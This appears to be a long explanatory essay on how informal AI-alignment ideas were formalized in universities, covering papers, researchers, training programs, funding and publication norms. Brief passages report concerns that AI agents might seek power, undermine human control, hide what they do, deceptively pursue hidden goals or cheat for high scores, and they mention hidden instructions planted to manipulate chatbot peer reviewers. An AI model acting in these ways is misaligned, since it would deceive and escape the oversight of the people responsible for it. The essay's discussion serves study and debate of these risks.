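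*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) begins with a bet on a binary digit of π too remote for any real computer to calculate. One option pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The other pays 0.6 for certain. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly, but intuitively it should take the 0.6.

In their model, an agent faces a series of decisions. In each round, it picks an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. Like Garrabrant and colleagues with their traders, they usually limited the hypotheses to those a computer can evaluate within a certain time.

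They call an agent rational if it meets two requirements:

1. It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
2. It has grounds for rejecting a hypothesis. The agent rejects a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If this happens in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. Over those tests, the running total of reward minus promise must fall without limit.

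Suppose the certain payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, and the alternative is always a bet on a new remote digit, worth 0.5 on average. One hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and predicts exactly that amount. Its prediction is always correct, so its total stays at 0 and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least 0.3 when the payment is 0.3 and at least 0.7 when it is 0.7.

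Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average, slightly more than promised. The agent's estimate must then eventually be at least 0.49 in every round. The same is true of any other number below 0.5.

A hypothesis that recommends the bet and predicts a reward of 0.9 overestimates the reward by 0.4 per test on average. The agent can reject it forever, as long as it keeps testing it occasionally. The tests can become increasingly rare, so in the long run they barely reduce the agent's average reward.

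Together, these hypotheses raise the agent's estimates to 0.5 and 0.7, or 0.6 on average. Because the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn 0.6 on average. Always taking the certain payment or always betting would earn only 0.5. The agent can meet both requirements only by learning to bet when the certain payment is 0.3 and to take the payment when it is 0.7.

### An offer that depends on the choice

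The same requirements handle problems in which the options depend on the agent. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about its own program would contradict itself. If it knew it would take the 0.5, the other option would be worth 1, so it would take that instead. If it knew it would take the other option, that option would be worth 0, so it would take the 0.5.

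An agent that meets the two requirements learns to take the certain payment of 0.5, because the hypothesis that promises 0.5 from it never fails. Whenever the agent tests the other option, it gets nothing, so every hypothesis that promises more than 0.5 from that option fails.

Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee sensible beliefs about what would happen if an agent's program took an action that it does not actually take. Oesterheld and his co-authors avoided the question because their model assigns no reward to options the agent didn't take. The agent judges a hypothesis only by the rounds in which it followed that hypothesis's recommendation.

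Oesterheld and colleagues proved that an agent with limited computing power can meet the requirements. If one option always guarantees some reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much, so in the long run nobody can trick it into a series of bets that is certain to lose.

They also proved that two such agents playing each other can settle on any pattern of play that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes mutual cooperation. The agents aim only for the highest reward in the current round, so fear of later punishment can't explain their cooperation. It could last if, for example, both agents test defection in the same rounds. Each then gets 1 point instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation, so a hypothesis that defecting earns more fails its tests. But mutual defection is also a possible outcome, so the theorem doesn't predict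 that rational agents will cooperate.

All of these guarantees concern the long run. The paper gives no advice on how to spend ten hours of computing time on a problem, or what odds to accept today on an unproved conjecture, and it argues that no theory could.

Oesterheld also worked on programs that read each other's code, which he discussed in the AXRP episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). FairBot searches for proofs, whereas Oesterheld's programs cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy what it does. If the probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about twenty steps on average.

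### Completing the 2016 proof

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student, also took up Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's result on the grain of truth problem. He writes in *Cole Wyeth* that he studies computer science at the University of Waterloo under Ming Li and is also advised by Marcus Hutter. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which he wrote with Hutter, Leike and Taylor, corrects and extends the earlier work.

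They wrote that the 2016 paper had not stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly. It had focused on players who use Thompson sampling in an unknown game, whereas the new paper also proves convergence for Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian players. They found it surprising that Bayesian players, who have no built-in reason to choose at random, can reach equilibria in which everyone chooses at random.

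The new paper also allows for more than two actions. Suppose a program that plays rock, paper, scissors returns rock 20% of the time and paper 30% of the time, and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle has to distribute the missing 50%, for example by treating the program as if it played rock 40%, paper 40% and scissors 20% of the time. With two actions, the oracle needs only one probability, because the other action gets the rest. With three, separate answers about each action might not add up to 100%, so Wyeth and his co-authors added the requirement that they do. They proved that such oracles exist and that a program can compute one in the limit.

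They also used the oracle to construct an agent that predicts its own actions and has consistent beliefs about them, which answered a question from a 2023 paper.

Wyeth is the only one of the four whose sole affiliation on the paper is a university. Leike listed Anthropic, Taylor listed the Median Group, and Hutter listed both ANU and Google DeepMind.

### When no model is right

The grain of truth theorems require the true environment to be on each player's list. An agent in the physical world can't meet that condition, because an exact description of the world would be far too complicated for it to use. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) instead lets a model describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The paper lists Alexander Appel at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory and Vanessa Kosoy at the Technion, a university in Israel.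 MIRI and ARIA, a British government research agency, helped fund the work.

Their model assigns each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes, where an ordinary model assigns only one. In each round, the environment may pick any distribution in the set, even in response to what the agent did earlier. The agent values each action by its worst case.

Suppose a delivery robot can use the stairs, where it succeeds 60% of the time, or a corridor where people get in its way. One model specifies only that its chance of success in the corridor is between 40% and 90%. In the worst case, the robot succeeds 60% of the time on the stairs and 40% in the corridor, so it should be able to make at least 60 of every 100 deliveries. Its regret is 60 minus the number it actually makes.

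The robot may also consider a second model, in which the chance of success in the corridor is between 80% and 90%. If people really are that helpful, both models are true, and a robot with low regret under both must make nearly 80 deliveries. A robot that plans for the worst case can therefore still take advantage of better conditions.

Appel and Kosoy proved limits on how fast regret grows. For tasks that an agent repeats in an environment with a fixed number of states, their bound grows with the square root of the number of attempts, while the best earlier bound grew with the number of attempts to the power of two thirds. After a million attempts, these factors are 1,000 and 10,000. The new bound depends more heavily on the number of states, so it is better only after enough attempts.

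Their method updates its beliefs with an algorithm that imitates a prediction market, as logical induction does. Like logical induction, it isn't computationally efficient. Whether an efficient algorithm could achieve similar regret is an open question.

### From forum posts to a thesis and a laboratory

In a LessWrong sequence called *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth proposed that the theory of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, should be a central framework for agent foundations. LessWrong writers often object that AIXI can't represent itself or cope with limited computing power. Wyeth wanted to state such objections rigorously and expected that many of the problems could be fixed. He also connected the sequence to his doctoral work, saying he probably wouldn't write his own introduction to AIXI until he needed one for his thesis.

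In 2026 he helped start AIXI Labs to continue the work. According to its announcement, the organization studies variants of AIXI mathematically, looks for safer designs, and then tries to apply them to agents built on language models. Its funders include the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute. The founders compared their long-term aims to MIRI's historical research mission. Unlike MIRI, which had made its research private by default in 2018, they planned to publish openly. They thought there was probably too little time left for their theory to speed up the development of more capable AI.

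Wyeth was moving from curiosity-driven work on agent foundations to direct safety research. He had become convinced that advanced AI might arrive quite soon, partly because his earlier view of language models' limits had led to poor predictions.

A reader objected that AIXI solves a different problem from the one AI developers face. AIXI maximizes its reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to teach a model how to behave, usually on short tasks where its behavior is fairly easy to judge. The objection is close to the point of Hadfield-Menell's game, in which the robot has to learn what the human wants. The founders acknowledged that their claim that powerful agents come to resemble AIXI "needs to be made more rigorous". Until they do that, theorems about AIXI are weak evidence about the systems that companies are building.

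### Moves to the companies

Hubinger had been a research fellow at MIRI for three years when he joined Anthropic as a safety researcher. He said he had nothing against MIRI and would go on doing theoretical work, but he thought events were speeding up and wanted to be "closer to the action". He considered Anthropic's safety research some of the best anywhere, but thought its work on more capable models was undoubtedly harmful in some ways, such as by increasing competition.

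Oesterheld made a similar move after finishing his doctorate. AXRP introduced him as a student in February 2026, but MATS's page *Caspar Oesterheld* now lists him at Redwood Research, a nonprofit. He works there, often with Anthropic, on how well AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check.

Hubinger explained his move as a way to be near the models that worried him, and Wyeth changed direction for a similar reason without joining a company. The usual explanation for such moves is money. Transformer reported that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips, and that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary. But Hubinger's and Oesterheld's theoretical work needed hardly any computing power.

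The moves have a downside for academic research. From around 2022, as companies like OpenAI and DeepMind turned their research into products, they restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

Christiano's path has been the least direct. According to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and later worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that rapid progress could lead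 to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

He warned that reinforcement learning could give AI agents reasons to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they were doing. This part of his argument is close to the forum ideas that Turner and Hubinger had formalized.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind is more optimistic. He told 80,000 Hours that the ordinary techniques companies already use will probably prevent a catastrophe. He said companies may well accidentally train models to deceive, but because the training tasks last a week or a month at most, the most likely result is a model that cheats to get a high score within that time. He argued that a model would need much longer-term goals to have a reason to take over the world. Hubinger and his co-authors had also made long-term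 goals a condition for deceptive alignment. Shah didn't rule out that deception learned on short tasks could carry over to long ones, but he didn't think anyone had shown that it would.

### Ten weeks or several years

Students who want to work on alignment now have options besides a doctorate or a visit to MIRI. MATS, the largest of the newer training programs described here, pairs fellows with mentors from AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. MATS announced that its autumn 2026 fellowship would last ten weeks and pay $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. The program also covers housing, meals and travel. The Singularity Institute did not pay its visiting fellows a stipend.

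MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a program of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest so far. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of people who completed applications:

| Cohort | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 |
| 7 | 878 |
| 8 | 1,454 |
| 9 | 1,296 |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 |

About 120 applicants, roughly one in eighteen, received offers for summer 2026. Language models screened the first applications and scored the later ones against fixed criteria. For experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 applicants then applied to individual mentors, who ranked them.

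MATS fellows vary widely in age and credentials, but some tangible research output is in practice a requirement, according to the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS.

MATS reports on its website that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety, and that the program has produced more than 215 publications in four years. Many of the people it selected already wanted to work in the field, so the 75% doesn't show how many would have done so without the program.

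A fellowship also gives people less time to change their minds about a problem than a doctorate does. Turner spent about a year trying to generalize his theorem on power before he succeeded. MATS offers some fellows an extension of six months or more, but most fellows start with a project that a mentor helped choose.

Many applicants seem to want both kinds of training. The share of applicants with a doctoral-level education rose from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth. It then appears to fall to 8% in the tenth, but the education figures for that cohort add up to only 75%, so the drop may be due to missing data.

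## Did the people decide which ideas were formalized?

Researchers such as Leike, Turner and Carey took informal ideas about AI into universities, but it may not have mattered who they were. Someone else might have formalized the same ideas a few years later, or the mathematics available at the time might have determined which ideas anyone could formalize. The table lists the main cases, the people who did the formal work and the tools they borrowed.

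| Idea | Informal source | Person | University | Borrowed formalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines whose beliefs describe themselves | MIRI's concern with self-modifying machines | Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Coherent probability, a fixed-point theorem |
| Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code | Vladimir Slepnev's draft, LessWrong discussions | Patrick LaVictoire, later Andrew Critch | Wisconsin–Madison, UC Berkeley | Löb's theorem |
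| Agents that reason about each other | MIRI's reflective oracles | Jan Leike | ANU | AIXI, Bayesian game theory |
| Robots unsure what people want | Few documented links to the forums | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | UC Berkeley | Inverse reinforcement learning, game theory |
| Robots that accept correction | The 2015 requirements from MIRI and Oxford | Ryan Carey | Oxford | Hadfield-Menell's game, then causal diagrams |
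| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro, Bostrom, the Alignment Forum | Alex Turner | Oregon State | Markov decision processes |
| Learned objectives | Posts by Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hubinger | Lauro Langosco, with David Krueger | Cambridge (Krueger) | Deep reinforcement learning, Bayesian comparison |
| Reward hacking | The 2019 paper on learned objectives | Joar Skalse | Oxford | Markov decision processes, geometry |
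| Choosing without unlimited thought | Logical induction | Caspar Oesterheld | Carnegie Mellon | Learning from repeated choices |

Every tool in the last column existed before the person took up the idea. A researcher's training, adviser, reviewers or funders could each have made a particular tool available. The table is also biased because it includes only ideas that somebody succeeded with.

### Training and familiar methods

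The researchers' earlier training explains some of these rows better than others. Critch had a doctorate in mathematics, and limiting the length of a proof is a mathematician's way to repair a theorem. Carey had trained in medicine and bioinformatics, which doesn't explain why he designed a game about a robot with a sign error. Leike had studied how to prove that programs stop, but he used Hutter's theory to work on the grain of truth problem.

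Researchers tend to trust the methods they know. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about research that collects data from human participants. Technical researchers tended to value such research less and collaborated across disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues attributed the differences largely to unfamiliar methods and incompatible ideas about what counts as evidence. Many participants also reported tensions with their mentors and institutions.

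That could explain why a mathematician looks for a theorem and an engineer looks for a benchmark. It doesn't explain why Turner, a computer scientist, spent years on power-seeking when his colleagues at Oregon State did not. He attributed this to his taste for confusing arguments. The survey is also indirect evidence, because it covered interviews and experiments on people rather than theorems. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference and acknowledged that people who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in human research.

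### One adviser, several formalisms

At ANU, Hutter clearly influenced which ideas his students formalized. He developed the theory of AIXI, and his students Leike and Wyeth both built on it. But students also choose their advisers. Carey was already working with causal diagrams when he began his doctorate under Robin Evans, so he may have picked an adviser to suit his method.

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley allows a better comparison. Russell worked with Hadfield-Menell on the game in which a robot learns what a person wants, and he advised two dissertations that pursued other ideas.

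Nicholas Hay asked which computations an agent should do before it acts, and how long it should think. Oesterheld's example of a choice between a certain 0.6 and a bet on a remote digit of π illustrates the problem. An agent that calculates the digit will win 1 from the bet half the time and take the 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.8 instead of 0.6. The calculation is therefore worth doing if it costs less than 0.2. If the certain payment were 0.95, the calculation would be worth only 0.025, so the value of thinking about one option depends on what the others offer.

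Hay, in *Principles of Metalevel Control*, treated such choices as Markov decision processes and related problems in Bayesian statistics. He proved bounds on how many computations an optimal agent performs, and results on how having several possible actions affects which computation it should choose. He then applied reinforcement learning to a program that plays the board game Hex by sampling possible continuations. The program learned which continuations to examine next, starting from a standard rule and arriving at better ones when it could do only a few computations.

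Garrabrant and his co-authors at MIRI worked on a related problem, how to hold sensible beliefs before a calculation finishes, and their solution used a market. Hay presented his problem as efficient decision-making, and his abstract doesn't mention MIRI or risks from AI. Both projects started from the fact that real reasoners run out of time, but they ended up with quite different mathematics.

Daniel Filan had much closer contact with MIRI, which he had visited in 2016. Yet his Berkeley dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), is mostly about whether neural networks have parts. He treated each network as a graph and looked for groups of neurons that connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. If networks divide up in this way, researchers might be able to read them as programs with several steps.

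He found that trained networks were typically easier to divide into such groups than networks with random starting weights, and often easier than random networks with the same distribution of weights. To test whether the groups were meaningful, he measured how much the network's performance depended on each group and how consistently the group's neurons responded to particular features of the input. Some groups did well on these tests, but not all.

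Filan's last chapter returns to a question from the forum. He trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun, the game in which agents had learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. The networks predicted well on test data. A coin in the game is worth 10, but when he altered the images from a high-scoring moment step by step to raise the predicted reward, the prediction reached 50 after 8 steps and 1,401 after 128, when almost the whole image was random-looking pixels. He concluded that if a trained agent's motives resemble these networks, the agent may competently pursue the wrong objective in a richer environment.

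He also reported that the usual tools did not clearly show what the networks were computing, which supports his earlier objection to Hubinger that researchers knew very little about the insides of networks.

Jacob Steinhardt, who sat on Filan's committee, wrote his dissertation at Stanford on robust learning, which includes the problem of learning from corrupted data. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) included his blog in a large collection of alignment writing and counted him as the most prolific author on aligning systems that turn inputs into outputs, such as language models. But a student could become interested in corrupted data without reading the alignment forums, so his interest in alignment isn't evidence that it gave him his topic.

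Russell's students didn't share a formalism, and contact with MIRI didn't reliably predict what someone would write. Advisers may have had the most influence by not objecting. Tadepalli trusted Turner to follow research directions that didn't yet make sense. According to the introduction to *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, an interview from his time at Cambridge, Krueger had no alignment research agenda as such and tried to enable his seven doctoral students to drive their own research. But acknowledgements pages wouldn't record cases where an adviser talked a student out of an alignment topic.

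### Similar ideas from elsewhere

Some of the ideas in the table would probably have reached universities anyway. In the 1980s, long before LessWrong existed, game theorists were writing about programs that read each other's code.

Beliefs about one's own beliefs are a better test of this question, because philosophers and MIRI worked on them at nearly the same time. Campbell-Moore got her topic from Leitgeb, so she would have written her dissertation on the problem even if Christiano had not been involved.

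The solutions differed, though, because the researchers wanted different things. Christiano and his co-authors were thinking about machines that reason with probabilities, so they kept the ordinary laws of probability. Campbell-Moore wanted formal languages that could express what people say and believe, and was willing to give up exact probabilities. In this case, the researchers decided how the idea was formalized but had much less say over whether it was formalized at all.

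### Ideas without a tool to borrow

Two of the best-known informal ideas are not in the table. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

A formal version would need a model of a person who can change in these ways, a rule for which changes count as improvements, and a method for combining the results. Social choice theory helps somewhat with combining preferences, but there is no standard model for the first two.

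Hadfield-Menell's game shows how a formalism can leave out the hard part of a problem. In the game, the human's preferences are a parameter θ, which the human knows from the start. Suppose Alice smokes but would want to stop if she thought about it for long enough. A robot that infers her preferences from her behavior will bring her cigarettes, unless its designers have already modeled the ways she makes mistakes. Yudkowsky was asking what Alice's θ ought to be, which the game treats as already settled.

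Logical counterfactuals are the other idea. They are statements about what would happen if a program did something that it provably doesn't do. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its program takes the $10. Now consider two statements:

- If the program took the $5, the agent would get $5.
- If the program took the $5, the agent would get a million dollars.

In classical logic both statements are true, because an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A good theory would keep the first statement and reject the second. Logical induction didn't provide such a theory, even though its creators included trained mathematicians who badly wanted one and had an institute to pay them.

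People who use Markov decision processes never have to ask what it means for an optimal agent to take a suboptimal action. Whoever writes the model specifies the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for every action, including those the agent will never take. Turner and Skalse could therefore compare optimal and suboptimal policies without addressing the question. Among university researchers, Oesterheld and his co-authors came closest to this question, and they avoided it by judging each option only on the rounds in which the agent actually tried that option.

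This is the best evidence that the available mathematics limited which ideas were formalized. Someone from the forums or a university department usually formalized an idea if a standard model already had a place for it, but without such a model even the people who cared most about the idea got stuck. There are only two examples of this, though, and somebody could yet find the missing mathematical tool.

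### What conferences accept

Theoretical work on idealized agents is rare at the main AI conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted from 2020 to 2025. The safety papers numbered 2,182. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, but only 37 of them, or 1.7%, were mainly about agent foundations. Here are some of the other counts:

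| Main subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Agent foundations | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |

Almost 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. Measurable failures suit such conferences, which may help explain why goal misgeneralization was taken up more easily than deceptive alignment. Langosco and his co-authors could count how often an agent missed a coin, whereas Hubinger and his co-authors gave a plausible account of how a model might hide its goal but had no such model to measure.

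The forums had a very different balance. Kirchner and colleagues compared 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum with 707 papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. They turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and an algorithm sorted the results into five clusters without using the authors' names. The largest cluster, with 988 articles, was about the conceptual foundations of alignment. That is around three in ten articles, but the exact share is unclear because the five clusters add up to 3,201 articles, more than the 2,845 in the two sources.

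Theoretical work mostly appeared on the forum and applied work on the preprint server. The most prolific authors on foundations included Stuart Armstrong, with 154 articles, Garrabrant with 95 and Demski with 94. Abbeel, Dragan and Russell were among the top five authors in the cluster on agents that learn from reward. Armstrong worked mainly through informal posts even though he held a university position at Oxford.

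Neither study shows that conferences rejected the theory. Silva counted only accepted papers, and many forum writers never submitted anything. The ten conferences also don't include specialist venues for logic or game theory, where some of this work would go. The language models read only titles and abstracts, and two of them agreed only moderately on whether safety was central to a paper, once Silva corrected for chance. Even if they had missed as many papers on agent foundations as they found, the share would be only about 3%.

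Kirchner and colleagues also counted documents, so a researcher who explained one idea in ten posts had ten times the weight of one who wrote a single paper. They acknowledged that the number of clusters was partly a subjective choice. Their original collection of preprints included few from after 2019, and they later used a classifier to find more. They didn't follow any idea from a post to a paper.

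Silva and Oduro were mainly interested in whose concerns the field addresses. Of the safety papers, 246 (about 11%) mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Part of the gap arises because Silva's definitions classify most research on social bias as ethics. To allow for this, Silva also looked at how abstracts described racial harm, whichever class the paper was in. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety.

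Silva and Oduro blame the field's intellectual roots, which they trace, following earlier critics, to eugenics and a narrow idea of who qualifies as human. The counts can't establish that history, but they fit a more modest version of the claim that people decided which ideas were formalized, in which researchers formalize the dangers that worry them and the communities that first worried about AI's dangers were thinking mainly about extinction.

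### Who paid

The main cases had several funders. The National Science Foundation paid for part of LaVictoire's time, MIRI supported Carey's paper and the 2019 paper on learned objectives, and Turner received money from his university and three nonprofits.

The evidence doesn't support a strong role for funders in choosing which ideas were formalized. The Future of Life Institute supported both Critch's theorem about proofs and Hadfield-Menell's game about preferences, but its projects should look alike if it had chosen the formalisms. Hadfield-Menell also published the game before Berkeley announced CHAI, so Open Philanthropy's grant to the center can't have produced the idea, though it gave later students such as Shah a place to work on similar ones.

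Money seems to have mattered more for who could spend years on a strange question than for which ideas were formalized. Transformer reported that US federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research, so most organizations turn to donors who worry about advanced AI, often with ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 toward what it calls "navigating transformative AI", including grants to nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. That total doesn't show how much went to theory. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

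Funders may have more influence over which research topics become popular now that the sums are larger. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, "misguided". He attributed that enthusiasm partly to Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students need advisers and funders need recipients. None of this shows that a grant changed any of the formalisms in the table. Turner's donors funded him while he worked on both a conventional algorithm and a theory of power.

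Critics outside the field see a wider form of control. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a journal special issue's claim that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists seem to limit what can be published in mainstream computer science. If so, the pressure would come from the AI industry, and it might affect the industry's critics more than researchers who work on Löb's theorem.

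### The culture of the field

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied the field's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future had merged into one community, with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

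They began with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models at a tech company while following the forums at night. Hubinger describes a similar path in his own career, which also ran through a student club and an effective altruism conference. This path skips the doctorate, which is a reason not to treat the dissertations in the table as the field's main output.

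Ahmed and her co-authors also described how quickly money could spread ideas. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for many organizations and projects that expanded the community's influence. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

Their study is good evidence that a common culture exists and reproduces itself. It can't show whether that culture led researchers to choose one formalism over another, because it doesn't compare ideas that became theorems with ideas that didn't. It also deliberately excludes neighboring communities, so it has no comparison group, such as computer scientists who reached the same problems through robotics.

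Interviews suggest the culture leaves room for disagreement. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 how an AI catastrophe might happen, which research would prevent it and what mistakes the field had made. The experts were more divided than an outsider might expect, but they had been asked to answer from their own model of the world instead of deferring to others, which would tend to bring out differences.

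For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. Those at universities were more skeptical than those at leading AI companies that automating AI research would cause explosive growth. This difference is equally consistent with institutions influencing beliefs and with people choosing institutions that suit their beliefs. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts, so the sample is small and partly reflects their own network.

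In 2022, Jacques Thibodeau and others surveyed alignment researchers about where they shared their work. According to the LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research*, "about half" named the Alignment Forum as their main platform. Such a survey is likely to reach people who use the forum, so the share across all relevant research may be lower.

None of these projects aimed to trace the origin of a research topic. Like the table, they are also biased toward people who stayed in the field. Thirteen people attended the July 2018 workshop in Berkeley. Turner and Hubinger later became well known for work on forum ideas, but the list of names doesn't show how many of the others tried to formalize something and gave up. A student who had read many LessWrong posts before graduate school and switched to computer vision in the second year would appear in none of the studies. A useful survey would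 ask everyone who attended a workshop or fellowship in a given year what they were working on five years later.

### Working outside peer review

David Krueger criticized the forums partly for a lack of clarity. In *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post, he urged alignment researchers to make their work legible to academics. He argued in the discussion that it is hard to be really clear about a word like "optimization" without formal notions or detailed experiments, even imaginary ones. He thought the forum had endorsed arguments that relied on unstated assumptions, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents". He wrote that machine learning researchers see this and conclude that the forum's writers are confident because they know so little.

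Turner's work illustrates what formalization adds. His formal model of instrumental convergence let Filan and Thorstad show that its predictions depend on how many states someone uses to describe an ending, a weakness no one had found during a decade of essays on the subject.

Others in the discussion doubted that peer review was the remedy. Academics read blog posts too, and many conference papers come with one because it is easier to follow. A researcher can avoid the forum's jargon in a blog post as easily as in a paper, and in far less time. Anyone who wants a citable document that looks like a paper can post a preprint without waiting for referees. One commenter also questioned the case for funders pushing everyone toward journals, because it assumed that almost everyone was making the same mistake.

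The argument from speed is stronger for tests of current models than for mathematical theory. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". That delay matters much more to someone testing a model that a company will soon replace than to someone working on Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955. But any delay can seem too long to people who believe powerful AI is very close. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects it within two years might think there is no time to stand around writing.

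Reviewers in computer science are also overworked, and some use chatbots to do their reviewing. ICML, a major machine learning conference, added a long statement to its ethics rules condemning the practice. It also banned authors from retaliating with hidden instructions for the chatbot to give a good review.

*Against EA community received wisdom* argues for peer review because most people who rely on research lack the time or knowledge to check it, so they need an institution to check it for them. The post adds that many communities have tried to design a good one, that peer review has spread to nearly every academic discipline, and that governments use it whenever they can. It describes forum comments and upvotes as a poor substitute. The argument is reasonable for a minister choosing between two reports, but weaker for the few specialists who can follow a proof about reflective oracles,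 since they would be the referees in either system.

Peer review might also reduce other problems caused by insularity. Language-processing researchers told the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often don't engage with academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. Another group compared research on AI "scheming" to the ape language studies of fifty years ago, in which enthusiastic researchers over-interpreted what they saw. The group pointed out that most papers on scheming were written by a small set of overlapping authors, all from a close community that expects powerful AI soon.

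Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations properly. Navaie scored all ten alone, and with so few papers, the result is compatible with a true rate of independent checking as high as 28%.

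The cases in the table don't settle the dispute. LessWrong readers corrected the axioms in MIRI's first draft on probability without a referee, while the flaws in the 2016 solution to the grain of truth problem weren't caught before publication and remained until Wyeth and his co-authors repaired them in 2025.
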